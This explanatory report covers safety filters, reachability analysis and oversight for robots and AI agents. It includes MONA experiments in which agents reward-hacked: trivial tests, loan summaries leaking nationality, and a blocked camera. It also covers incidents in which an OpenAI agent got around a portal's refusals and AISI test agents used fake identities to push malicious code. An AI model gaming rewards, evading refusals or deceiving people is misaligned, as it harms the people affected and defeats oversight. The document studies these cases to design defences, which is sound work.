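Even if the task policy is short-sighted, a reachability filter has a fallback policy that plans far ahead. The fallback chooses the action that maximizes the smallest future safety margin, over an unlimited future and against the worst possible disturbance. In this report, *agency* means choosing actions to bring about distant outcomes, and the fallback seems to fit that description.

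How often the fallback is in control depends on the task policy. A competent policy may never trigger it. In the racing study, the switching filter intervened for about a fifth of the driving time. When the quadrotor began learning, only the fallback kept it in the air.

The fallback could be an agent even though it only looks up actions in a table. A chess program can play an endgame perfectly from a table of stored positions, and its moves still lead to a checkmate that may be dozens of moves away. Whether the fallback is an agent depends on how the table selects the actions. If the fallback were always in control, it would keep increasing the margin long after the danger had passed. Suppose the braking car can also reverse and is standing 10 m from the wall. Reversing raises the smallest margin it will have from then on, so the fallback would back away from the wall for as long as the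 road allowed.

This could be dangerous if the fallback had a wider choice of actions. Suppose a household robot can lock doors, and its failure set contains every collision with a person. In the worst case, anyone in the room might run into the robot, so locking people out would increase the margin it can guarantee. The best avoidance policy might therefore lock them out, which means a fallback designed only for safety could take control away from people.

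The main argument against calling the whole filter an agent is that the filter requires only a sufficient margin. The switching filter returns control once the task policy's proposal keeps V at zero or above, so the car does not keep reversing. A barrier filter does not maximize the margin either, because it chooses the permitted action nearest to the proposal. These rules limit when the filter acts but still allow drastic interventions. If the household robot's V is about to fall below zero, a switching filter may lock the doors and then reject every proposal to unlock them.

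But a filter does not need an optimizing fallback. Full braking and the F-16's roll and pull-up are fixed manoeuvres, and the filter's foresight comes from predicting whether they would work. A filter with a fixed manoeuvre intervenes earlier than it would with the best avoidance policy, but engineers know in advance what the manoeuvre will be. For an agent with many possible actions, that predictability seems worth the loss of performance. This kind of filter comes closest to having foresight without agency, because it predicts distant failures but does not choose among actions to bring about distant outcomes.

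### Foresight from an overseer

A filter with a fixed fallback still leaves a short-sighted mining robot at the poorer seam. The training method MONA could get the robot to move. At each step the agent maximizes

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the step seems for the future. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the agent's own policy is optimal over the long term.

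For the mining robot, this approval is the discounted value of what follows each option. Moving scores 0 + 27 = 27 and staying scores 1 + 24.3 = 25.3, so the robot moves, although it is trained to optimize only one step at a time. A robot trained to maximize long-term reward would behave the same way, so we can't infer an agent's training horizon from its behaviour alone. But ordinary reinforcement learning can discover high-reward plans that nobody foresaw, whereas MONA reinforces only steps that look good to the overseer.

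Farquhar and colleagues tested this in settings where an agent could earn a high reward through a plan its designers did not want. The first two settings had two steps each and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both training methods used the same rewards, but MONA did not let the reward for a later step influence the training of an earlier step.

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning produced | What MONA produced |
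|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem | Better programs, despite a lower measured reward |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone revealed the nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

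In the programming task, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning began to cheat strongly after about 500 training steps. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list already in order. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The result held across ten training runs for each method.

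The loan data made cheating easy to measure. The applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Over five runs, MONA agents came close to this limit, while the other agents exceeded it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the other agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not.

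The box task used a 4 × 4 grid and lasted up to 50 steps, so the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When approval was very inaccurate, an agent trained with a one-step horizon often failed to do the task at all, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without leading the agent to cheat.

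The protection also requires the approval to reflect what the overseer expects, without using the actual outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to reveal nationality through the tone of its summaries, although its training still covered only one step.

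The overseer's mistakes therefore matter. Suppose the mining robot's overseer doesn't know that the pillar holds up the roof and thinks the robot could carry on as before after taking it. Grabbing the pillar would then score 5 + 24.3 = 29.3, and the robot would choose it over moving. MONA would not prevent this, because the harmful plan takes only one step. A filter with an accurate model of the roof would block the grab, and the robot would need the overseer's approval only to find the richer seam.

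The two methods could therefore complement each other, but the experiments did not combine them. MONA removes a training incentive and does not check the finished agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may still pursue long-term plans for other reasons, such as a character it acquired elsewhere in training. They are also doubtful about confining AI agents to a set of safe actions. They say it is possible to prevent an agent from permanently deleting files, but in the real world there are usually very many ways to bring about the same result, so it is hard to specify a safe set that excludes them all.

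## Stating what counts as failure

A safety filter's guarantee covers only the failures that someone has specified in its failure set, and nothing else in the filter checks whether that set is correct. The quadrotor's failure set contained only altitudes, so even a better value function or fallback would not have protected a hand on the floor.

### What makes a collision easy to define

Most of the examples so far concern collisions, which have four convenient features:

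- Sensors can measure the distance between two objects.
- A collision happens at a definite moment.
- The present state settles whether there is a collision, whatever happened earlier.
- Almost everyone agrees that a collision is a failure.

Many harms an AI agent could cause lack at least one of these features, and engineers can make up for only some of the missing ones.

### Harm that builds up

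A worker's exposure to radiation can become dangerous even if no single hour of it is, and payments that are each acceptable can add up to overspending. In such cases, failure can't be determined from the present state alone, because it depends on the past. The usual remedy is to add a running total of the dose or spending to the state.

Suppose an AI agent has a budget of £1,000 and rents a server for £50 a day. The server looks the same on the first day as on the thirtieth, so a filter that monitors only the server cannot determine when to stop the agent. We can fix this by adding the total spent so far, b, to the state. Each day b grows by 50, and the margin function is g = 1,000 − b.

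Suppose also that the agent must give three days' notice to cancel the server. It will then pay at least another £150, so while the server is running the safety value function is

V = 1,000 − b − 150 = 850 − b

The filter has to cancel when b reaches £850. At £900 the agent is still within its budget, but it can no longer avoid overspending. The notice period corresponds to the car's stopping distance, and the filter handles both with the same recursion.

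The shield for the water tank used this method when it recorded how long the valve still had to keep its setting. Researchers have also tested a budget on an AI agent that shops. However, the method makes the computation larger. Recording b to the nearest £10 gives 101 possible totals, so each original state becomes 101 states. Some histories can't be recorded as a single number. For example, an agent might reveal who a patient is by disclosing several facts that are harmless separately. To prevent this, the filter must remember which facts the agent has disclosed, and with 100 facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

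### Learning failure from examples

Other harms are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles, where failure means spilling the sweets. The robot's cameras cannot show where the sweets are inside the bag, and it would be extremely difficult to write an equation for how a soft bag full of sweets moves.

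The team replaced the equations and the formula with three components learned from data:

1. An *encoder* turns camera images into a *latent state*, a long list of numbers that summarises what the images show.
2. A *transition model* predicts the next latent state from the recent ones and the robot's action. Together with the encoder, it forms a *world model*.
3. A *failure classifier* gives each latent state z a number ℓ(z), which should be negative if sweets have spilled and positive otherwise.

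The data came from 1,300 recorded runs. In 1,000 of them the robot moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it lifted the bag and spilled. The researchers labelled the images by hand.

To compute a value function, they applied the usual recursion with ℓ(z) as the margin and the world model's predictions, averaged over any randomness, in place of the equations of motion. The latent state for the bag has about 98,000 numbers, which is far too many for a grid. They instead estimated a discounted version of the value function by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the filter could learn without the robot spilling more sweets.

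The classifier only has to detect a spill after it has happened, and the recursion computes which earlier states lead to one. Nakamura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated arm that lifts a green block from between two red ones. In one unsafe run of 28 steps, the classifier detected a failure only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function marked the state as unsafe at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip.

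To test the filter on the real arm, the team trained a task policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening for those demonstrations, so the policy learned a bad grip without ever spilling. Without the filter, it spilled at least one sweet in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the sweets. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single sweet in 3 of them. The filter did not hinder a more careful policy, which lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

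These results show that a filter can substantially reduce a harm that nobody has defined mathematically. The filter has no guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may each contain errors. It worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the transition model had not learned how they move.

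The labels also depend on a judgement about what matters. In the tests, losing one sweet counted as a failure, although a household might accept that in exchange for a faster robot. Developers of text filters make a similar judgement when they use a classifier trained to recognise offensive language.

### When the filter is wrong about the unfamiliar

A learned filter can be confidently wrong about situations missing from its data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained on data in which the car never entered a forbidden region. The model predicted that a car entering the region would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter classified driving into the region as safe.

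The recursion makes such errors worse because it uses the highest predicted value among the available actions. A wrongly optimistic prediction for one action is enough to make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable, and the fallback may then choose that action.

Seo and colleagues add a measure of the model's uncertainty to the state. They train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much the networks disagree. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little. The measure is meant to exclude randomness that more data could not remove. For example, well-trained networks should all predict even odds for a fair coin toss, so they should agree even though the result is unpredictable.

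Let q be the disagreement and ε a threshold. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − q) }

where κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if q exceeds ε. The failure set now includes unfamiliar situations as well as known failures, and the recursion steers the robot away from both.

The team chose ε using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from data kept out of training. Each held-out run receives a score close to its highest disagreement. With 99 such runs and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, ε would be the 95th smallest score. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of scoring no higher than ε. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar run as unfamiliar, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger.

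In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The team ran each filter from 1,000 starting conditions.

| What the filter avoids | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
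| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The filter that also accounted for uncertainty allowed a third fewer failures than the one that avoided only known failures, but it intervened about five times as often. A cruder measure of uncertainty, which does not separate lack of knowledge from randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Even the best of these filters allowed a failure in about one run in five, so they fall far short of the guarantees available for simpler machines.

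Seo and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. Their method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unknown disturbs it during the run.

### Disputed and unforeseen harm

A classifier needs labels, and people may disagree about them. Suppose ten reviewers label messages that an AI agent might send, and each objects to a different 5%. A filter that blocks whatever any reviewer objects to will block half the messages, while one that blocks only what a majority objects to will block none. More data will not settle which rule is right, because the reviewers disagree about values, not facts. Somebody with authority has to choose a rule. The filter can then enforce it consistently, but that is not evidence that the choice was fair.

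Designers can't label harms they haven't foreseen, but treating unfamiliar situations as failures helps when such a harm arises in a situation that looks new. In one simulated test, Seo and colleagues trained a car's world model only on safe runs, and the filter still identified most of the states from which the car would enter the forbidden region. But an agent can also do unforeseen harm through familiar actions. For example, it may send 10,000 polite enquiries to an office with two employees, each similar to messages in its training data. Many new situations are also harmless, and an agent that avoids everything new is of little use for research.

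Engineers can add a harm to the failure set after it has occurred, but by then the first victim has already suffered it. For value-based filters like the one for the Skittles bag, they must also recompute the value function.

### Limiting the means

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what an agent may use instead of defining the harm. They can list the computers it may contact, the accounts it may use and how much it may spend. Any attempt to contact an unlisted computer then counts as a failure, regardless of its purpose.

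Such limits have most of the advantages of collisions as a definition of failure. Software can check them, each violation happens at a definite moment, and people who disagree about harm may still agree on a list. They also partly answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection that an agent can usually reach a forbidden result in many ways. A list of permitted methods rules out all others, including those nobody has thought of. Enforcing the list requires little prediction, since the filter can block a forbidden connection when the agent proposes it. A spending limit may still require some, as in the example of the server's notice period.

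The limits don't prevent harm done by permitted means. An agent with one email account and no money can still send a libellous message. A permitted website may pass the agent's words on to people and systems not on the list. Separate limits can also add up, so ten agents with £1,000 each may spend £10,000 on one bad plan. Every limit strict enough to prevent much harm also forbids some useful actions. Two incidents from 2026 give an idea of how much useful action such limits can forbid.

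### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal holds statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the magazine Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the government in September.

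The table lists failure sets that someone could have written beforehand.

| Failure set | Would it have covered the access? | Useful actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing patient records | No, on OpenAI's account | Almost none |
| Breaking the law | Uncertain | Almost none |
| Contacting any site not on a list | Only if the list left out the portal | Looking up the portal's public statistics |
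| Using a site in any way not on a list | Yes | Every legitimate use that nobody had listed |
| Getting around a refusal | Yes, if the monitor recognised it | Some legitimate second attempts |

The most obvious definition of harm, a leak of patients' data, would not have covered the incident, and a definition based on illegality might not have either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, although the police said only that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. To build a filter that blocked illegal access, designers would have had to answer a legal question that the authorities had not settled.

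A list of permitted sites also works badly here. The portal publishes statistics on medical spending, which the agent was researching, so a sensible list would probably have included it. A list of permitted uses would have been more precise. It could have allowed the agent to read published reports and nothing else. That is manageable for one portal, but a research agent may visit hundreds of sites, and each would need its own list. The drawbacks of a list also depend on how the sites are built. After the incident, the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to move to the government's better-protected open data platform. If the data had already been there, a list of permitted sites could have left out the old portal with little loss.

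Forbidding the agent to get around a refusal seems the best of these options. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly refused the agent's requests. But evasion is hard to tell from an honest second attempt. A researcher who cannot open one page may reasonably look for the same figures on another, and a strict rule would forbid that too.

The rule's author must also decide whether an unsuccessful attempt counts as a failure. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, at first described the agent's contact with three other government sites as normal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents later released in parliament show the agent had tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one of those sites before it turned to the Medicare portal. A rule that counted this attempt as a failure could have stopped the agent before it reached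 the portal. But a rule against every request for unpublished data would also forbid applying for access in the ordinary way.

The measures adopted since then leave some of these questions open. OpenAI's head of strategy told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and has an alarm for unexpected internet use (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). He said these measures allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Such an alarm can shorten the delay, but unlike a filter, it does not prevent the access. Australia also plans to make companies report "misaligned behaviour", according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Infobae notes that the government's statement did not define when a model counts as out of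 control.

### Fake identities in a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a security challenge inside a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

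AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and allowed internet access so the agents could download tools. It cautions that these conditions don't reflect how the public uses the models, and that it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

A failure set defined as "escaping the test environment", though natural for such a test, would have missed the incident, because the agents already had permission to use the internet and did not break out. "Causing damage outside the test" would also have been too narrow if the monitor checked only for damage that had already happened. A filter would have had to treat the maintainer as a possible disturbance and assume that they might approve the code. On that assumption, the agent lost control of the outcome once it submitted the code, so the filter should have blocked the submission. This requires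 a monitor that can recognise malicious code and predict where it might end up.

A ban on deceiving people would have covered the fake identities. But a security challenge may require an agent to attack simulated users and accounts, and deceiving them may be part of the task. The monitor would then have to tell real people from simulated ones, which the agent itself may not have done reliably.

Limits on means would have been more practical. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the maintainer, but none of the agents could have downloaded tools either. Removing access would have restricted all 122 runs to prevent the actions found in 10. A narrower limit could have let the agents download approved tools but forbidden them to create accounts, post or send messages outside the simulation. It would have covered both the fake identities and the submitted code. The main drawbacks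 would have been that the agents could not use tools that nobody had approved in advance, and that the test of what an attacker could do would have been less realistic.

That drawback seems acceptable for a test whose intended targets were all simulated. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of test, along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. A list of permitted sites would not be enough by itself, because the software project was on GitHub, where people both download tools and submit code. A filter that allowed GitHub would also have to distinguish downloading from posting.

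## From six state variables to an AI agent: the scaling gap

After choosing a failure set, designers must find the states from which failure is unavoidable. The exact method computes these states on a grid, which works only for machines that a handful of variables can describe. With 100 points per variable, the braking car's two variables, distance and speed, need a grid of 10,000 points. Six variables need 10¹² points, and ten need 10²⁰. Engineers call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

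*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) puts the practical limit at six variables. Grids used in practice near that limit are much coarser than 100 points per variable. The paper's grid for a five-variable race car held about 91 million values, or roughly 39 points per variable, and took up 0.7 GB. With the same number of points per variable, a ten-variable grid would need about 64 million GB.

An AI agent built on a language model is far beyond this limit. It writes its actions in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token actions. The agent's state includes the web pages it may read, the programs it runs and the people it deals with, and nobody knows how to write all of that as a list of variables.

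Researchers have found several ways past six variables, but most of them weaken the guarantee.

### Splitting or shrinking the problem

*Decomposition* divides a system into parts and analyses each on its own grid. Splitting ten variables into two groups of five reduces the number of cells from 10²⁰ to 2 × 10¹⁰. The result is exact if the parts have separate controls, do not affect each other, and whether each part fails depends only on its own variables.

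The parts of most real systems do interact. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) gives an example with three vehicles, one of which, the pursuer, tries to cause a collision. Engineers usually compute the unsafe region for each pair of vehicles and merge the results. This misses states in which the pursuer can force the other two to hit each other, because the manoeuvre that saves one from the pursuer takes it into the other's path. The merged region is too small, so a filter that relied on it could intervene too late.

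A *reduced-order model* keeps only some of the variables, as the quadrotor's filter did with altitude and vertical speed. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, prove that a guarantee for the small model carries over to the full system under certain conditions. The main ones are:

- The failure set depends only on the slow variables, which the small model keeps.
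- If the slow variables and the action stayed fixed, the fast variables would quickly settle at the values the small model assumes.
- The controller satisfies the barrier condition with a margin to spare.

If the fast variables settle quickly enough, the full system stays safe when it starts within a somewhat smaller set of states. This set grows as the fast variables settle faster.

The braking car's model, for instance, ignores the time its brakes take to build up force. If the force has a time constant of 0.1 seconds, meaning it closes about 63% of the gap to its target in that time, the car needs about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, so an extra 2 m of room is enough. With a time constant of 0.01 seconds, it needs only 0.2 m extra.

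Di Gregorio and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a two-joint robot arm and a six-joint industrial arm. The method preserves more of the original guarantee than the other ways to scale up, but engineers must know how the omitted variables behave.

### Learning the value function

Bansal and Tomlin replace the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs the safety value V. Training requires no examples of correct values. It samples about 65,000 states at random, measures how far the network is from satisfying the continuous-time reachability equation at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Training starts at the final moment, when V equals the margin function, and gradually includes earlier times.

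They first tried a three-variable pursuit game with a known solution. After 16 hours of training, the network misclassified 0.43% of the states by volume. They then described the same game with six variables, using each vehicle's own position and heading. Training took 17 hours, and the accuracy was nearly the same. Their largest examples were the three vehicles, with nine variables, which took 20 hours, and two cars passing a stranded one, with ten variables, which took 25 hours.

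The training time therefore grew far more slowly than a grid would have. But the six-variable game was the three-variable game in another form, and the two largest examples had no exact solution to check against. Bansal and Tomlin suggest that the value functions of many common robots may have a simpler structure than the number of variables implies, but they do not expect to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. They also acknowledge that the network will make errors, which makes safety difficult to guarantee.

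ISAACS learns from simulated contests instead. One network acts as the fallback policy, a second chooses disturbances to make it fail, and a third, the *critic*, estimates V. Training updates the disturbance network more often than the fallback so that the disturbance network can adapt to the fallback's current behaviour. The fallback also plays against earlier versions of the disturbance network, which keeps it from learning to beat only the latest one.

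Hsu and colleagues tested the method on the five-variable race car because they could still compute the exact answer. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. They then built three filters from the networks and tested them against the exact worst-case disturbance. They started each run from a state where the fallback could keep the car safe but the task policy alone would fail.

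| How the filter checks an action | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|
| Uses the critic's estimate | 94% |
| Simulates the fallback against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Simulates the fallback against every disturbance within the bound | 100% |

The last filter computes a region that contains every state the car could reach under the permitted disturbances, and requires that region to avoid the failure set for 50 steps, or five seconds. Hsu and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe for the simulated period, and for all future time if the simulation ends in a known safe set. However, the calculation needs the car's equations of motion.

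Adding a small safety threshold to the critic's estimate also prevented every failure in the test, but the threshold needed tuning, and there was no proof that it would always be enough.

Later work has applied adversarial training to much larger systems. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its version of the training converges, but only locally, so the resulting policy may be good only compared with similar policies. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses this method for a four-legged robot with 62 observed quantities and 12 controls, and tests the robot against a human opponent in a game of touchdown.

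In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a filter for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The robot must jump a 25 cm gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards. In simulation, a trained opponent pushed it with forces of up to 30 N. A filter that only avoided failure kept the robot safe in 85.6% of 1,000 runs, but the robot completed the task in 0.7%. A filter that also accounted for reaching the far side and staying safe there raised the success rate to 86.9%. The real robot also made the jump with this filter.

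That result is impressive for a system with 36 variables, but the simulated robot still failed in about one run in eight. If the values were exact, the paper's theorem would rule out falls from any start where the task was achievable, apart from some boundary cases. Oh and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't automatically extend to learned values.

### A prediction is not a proof

An exact computation applies the recursion to every cell of the grid. Training a network only reduces the error at sampled states, so the network's values everywhere else are predictions. Engineers can test those predictions on new states. If they find no errors at 1,000 random states, they can say with 95% confidence that the network is wrong at fewer than about 0.3% of states. Oh and colleagues recommend using conformal prediction to get probabilistic guarantees for learned safe sets and filters. Seo and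 colleagues used the same statistical method to set their uncertainty threshold.

Such a guarantee may be correct and still fail to protect the machine. Suppose the network for the braking car is wrong only when the car is 38 to 40 m from the wall and moving at 20 to 20.5 m/s. It marks these states as safe, although the car can no longer stop in time. If the car can be up to 100 m from the wall and travel at up to 30 m/s, these make up 1/3,000 of all states. A test of 1,000 random states has a 72% chance of missing all of them, and the claim that the network is wrong about fewer than 0.3% of states would still be true.

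Now suppose the car coasts towards the wall at 20 m/s and the filter checks it ten times a second. The car moves 2 m between checks, so it enters the patch on every run. At 41 m from the wall, the filter lets it coast to 39 m. The filter rejects the next step and brakes, but the car still hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

The test covered randomly chosen states, which are not distributed like the states a task policy visits. A capable policy can make this problem worse. If the network wrongly marks a high-reward shortcut as safe, training will tend to lead the policy there, because the filter blocks the other dangerous shortcuts. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the filter.

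The race car experiment is some evidence of this effect. The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4%, but the filter that relied on it failed in 6% of the attacked runs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each run passes through many states and the team chose difficult starting points. They still show that a low error rate across states does not ensure an equally low failure rate under attack.

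Testing complete runs with the actual task policy would have revealed the patch. But the result would apply only to that policy under the tested conditions, so engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the policy or it faced new opponents. They would also need about three billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a billion runs.

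The table compares the methods.

| Method | Largest example described here | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grid | About six variables | Robust, apart from numerical error |
| Decomposition | Three vehicles, nine variables in total | Robust if the parts do not interact; otherwise it may miss dangers |
| Reduced-order model | Six-joint arm, in simulation | Robust from a smaller safe set, if the omitted variables settle quickly |
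| Neural solution of the reachability equation | Ten variables, in simulation | None proved |
| Adversarial learning | 36 variables, on a real robot | None proved for the learned filter |
| Adversarial learning with a check of every permitted disturbance | Five variables, in simulation | Robust for the simulated period, if the dynamics are known |
| Statistical check | Any system that engineers can sample | Probabilistic, under the sampled conditions |

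### Dimension, dynamics and disturbances

Scaling a filter to an AI agent involves three problems that people often treat as one: the number of variables, the model of the dynamics and the bound on disturbances.

Researchers have made the most progress in handling more variables. Learned filters now work on robots with dozens of them, and the filter for the bag of Skittles used a latent state of about 98,000 numbers. An agent's 10¹⁰² possible actions are also less of an obstacle than their number suggests, because the filter has to evaluate only the action the agent proposes. If it rejects that action, finding the best alternative would require a search, but using a fixed fallback would not. Researchers have made less progress on proofs. The theorem by Oh and colleagues on filtered learning assumes the least-restrictive filter, which nobody can compute for systems of this size.

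Simulating the dynamics is a separate difficulty. The four-legged robot's filter did not need equations of motion, but its training needed a simulator that could return the next state for any combination of state, action and disturbance. Physics engines can do this for robots, and engineers can do something similar for a coding agent by first running its commands on a copy of the files. But no simulator can reliably predict how a company will respond to a particular email. A language model could predict a plausible reply, but the filter would then depend on a learned model of the world as well as a learned value function, with no exact answer to check either against.

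Even with a good simulator, engineers must still decide which disturbances to allow for. They can require a robot to withstand pushes of up to 30 N, but there is no obvious equivalent limit for what other people and AI agents might do. In their review of safety filters, Hsu and colleagues point out that a model can fit any recorded history if its set of disturbances is large enough. Their extreme example is a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. This model is consistent with every possible observation, but no action is safe under it.

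Adaptive filters narrow the bound by observing how people move. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues) includes both the robot's changing uncertainty and its ability to respond as events unfold in the safety analysis. Suppose a car will be able to tell within half a second whether a cyclist is turning. If it will still have time to respond, it can wait instead of leaving room for both possibilities throughout. The filter must still allow for people who behave predictably for a while and then do something else.

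Another option is to narrow the failure set. In the touchdown game, a collision counts against whichever player was approaching the other faster. This makes the robot responsible only for collisions it can reasonably be expected to prevent. The rule is sensible for a game, but a person injured by a robot may not accept it.

### Would a few variables be enough?

A more optimistic view is that modelling a few safety-relevant variables might be enough for an AI agent's filter, as it was for the quadrotor's. An agent with a payment account is a favourable test of this idea because money is easy to count.

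Suppose the account holds £1,000, and failure means that it becomes overdrawn. Let b be the balance and c the total of payments the agent has approved but the bank has not yet taken. If only the agent can spend from the account, the safety value function is

V = b − c

The filter blocks any payment larger than V. It needs only the amount of an order, however the agent words it. If an order is in a foreign currency and its cost in pounds can rise by at most 5% before the bank takes the money, the filter sets aside £105 for every £100 ordered.

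The optimists are right about this failure set, because two state variables are enough, the bank's arithmetic gives the dynamics, and the disturbance has a clear bound. The guarantee holds whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as every payment passes through the filter and the exchange rate stays within its bound.

The model becomes less adequate if failure means owing more than the company can pay. If the agent accepted a £5,000 offer by email, it could create a debt without making a payment, so b and c would not change and the filter would still compute V = £1,000. To prevent this, the filter would have to recognise commitments in ordinary language. The theorem by Di Gregorio and colleagues does not apply directly to a payment account, but its first condition identifies the problem, because failure now depends on something the small model leaves out.

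Fraud is even harder to prevent. A fake invoice for £400 would leave £600 in the account, so the filter would allow the payment. The company could add a list of approved bank accounts, with only one more variable to record whether the recipient is on it. This would stop payments to strangers, but an approved supplier could still charge for goods it never sent. The filter would then need delivery records, and somebody would have to decide how far to trust them. With each addition, the filter has to account for more of the outside world, including what other people will do, which is hard to predict.

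The two-variable filter is still worth having because it caps the company's losses through payments from the account at £1,000. But some purchases can do far more harm than their price suggests. If the agent spent £20 on a stolen password, the account balance would be the same as if it had bought a £20 train ticket.

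## Filters on the text that language models generate

Text is harder to measure than a bank balance, but it is easier to predict in one respect, because the language model's own computations determine what it will write. Several research groups have therefore built safety filters that act while a model is writing. These filters define failure as a harmful response and use a learned classifier to identify harmful responses.

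### Text as a dynamical system

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the text. For a safety filter, the state can therefore be the text so far and the action can be the next token. Such a filter intervenes by rejecting tokens.

Other filters work inside the model. Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token it processes. For these filters, the state is an activation, and the action is a change to its numbers, which affects the tokens that follow.

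If the model always selects the most probable token (*greedy decoding*), each text has only one continuation, which engineers can find by running the model. If the model instead selects tokens at random according to their probabilities, the random choice acts as a disturbance.

A harmful response, unlike a crash, can be discarded before it affects anyone. A developer could let the model finish, run the classifier on the whole response and withhold any response that the classifier judges harmful. This check would catch every failure that the classifier can recognize in a finished response. Predicting failure earlier is mainly useful when users see the words as the model generates them, when finishing bad responses would waste too much computation, or when the filter can steer the response towards something better.

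### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply reachability analysis to text. Their method, BRT-Align, takes its name from the backward reachable tube. The state z is the activation of the latest token at the model's 20th layer. The margin is

ℓ(z) = 0.5 − c

where c is the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A small neural network learns the value function from a version of the earlier discounted recursion, with γ = 0.99:

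V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) }

At the last token, V equals ℓ. Suppose only the last word of a four-token response is an insult, so the margins are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.3. Calculated backwards, V is −0.30 at the last token, −0.29 at the third and second, and −0.28 at the first. The first token therefore has a negative value although the text is still inoffensive at that point. When the filter is running, the later tokens do not exist yet, so the network has to estimate V from the activation.

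The steering rule has a threshold α and a maximum push R:

- If V(z) is above α, leave the activation alone.
- Otherwise, sample pushes no longer than R and apply the one that gives the highest V.

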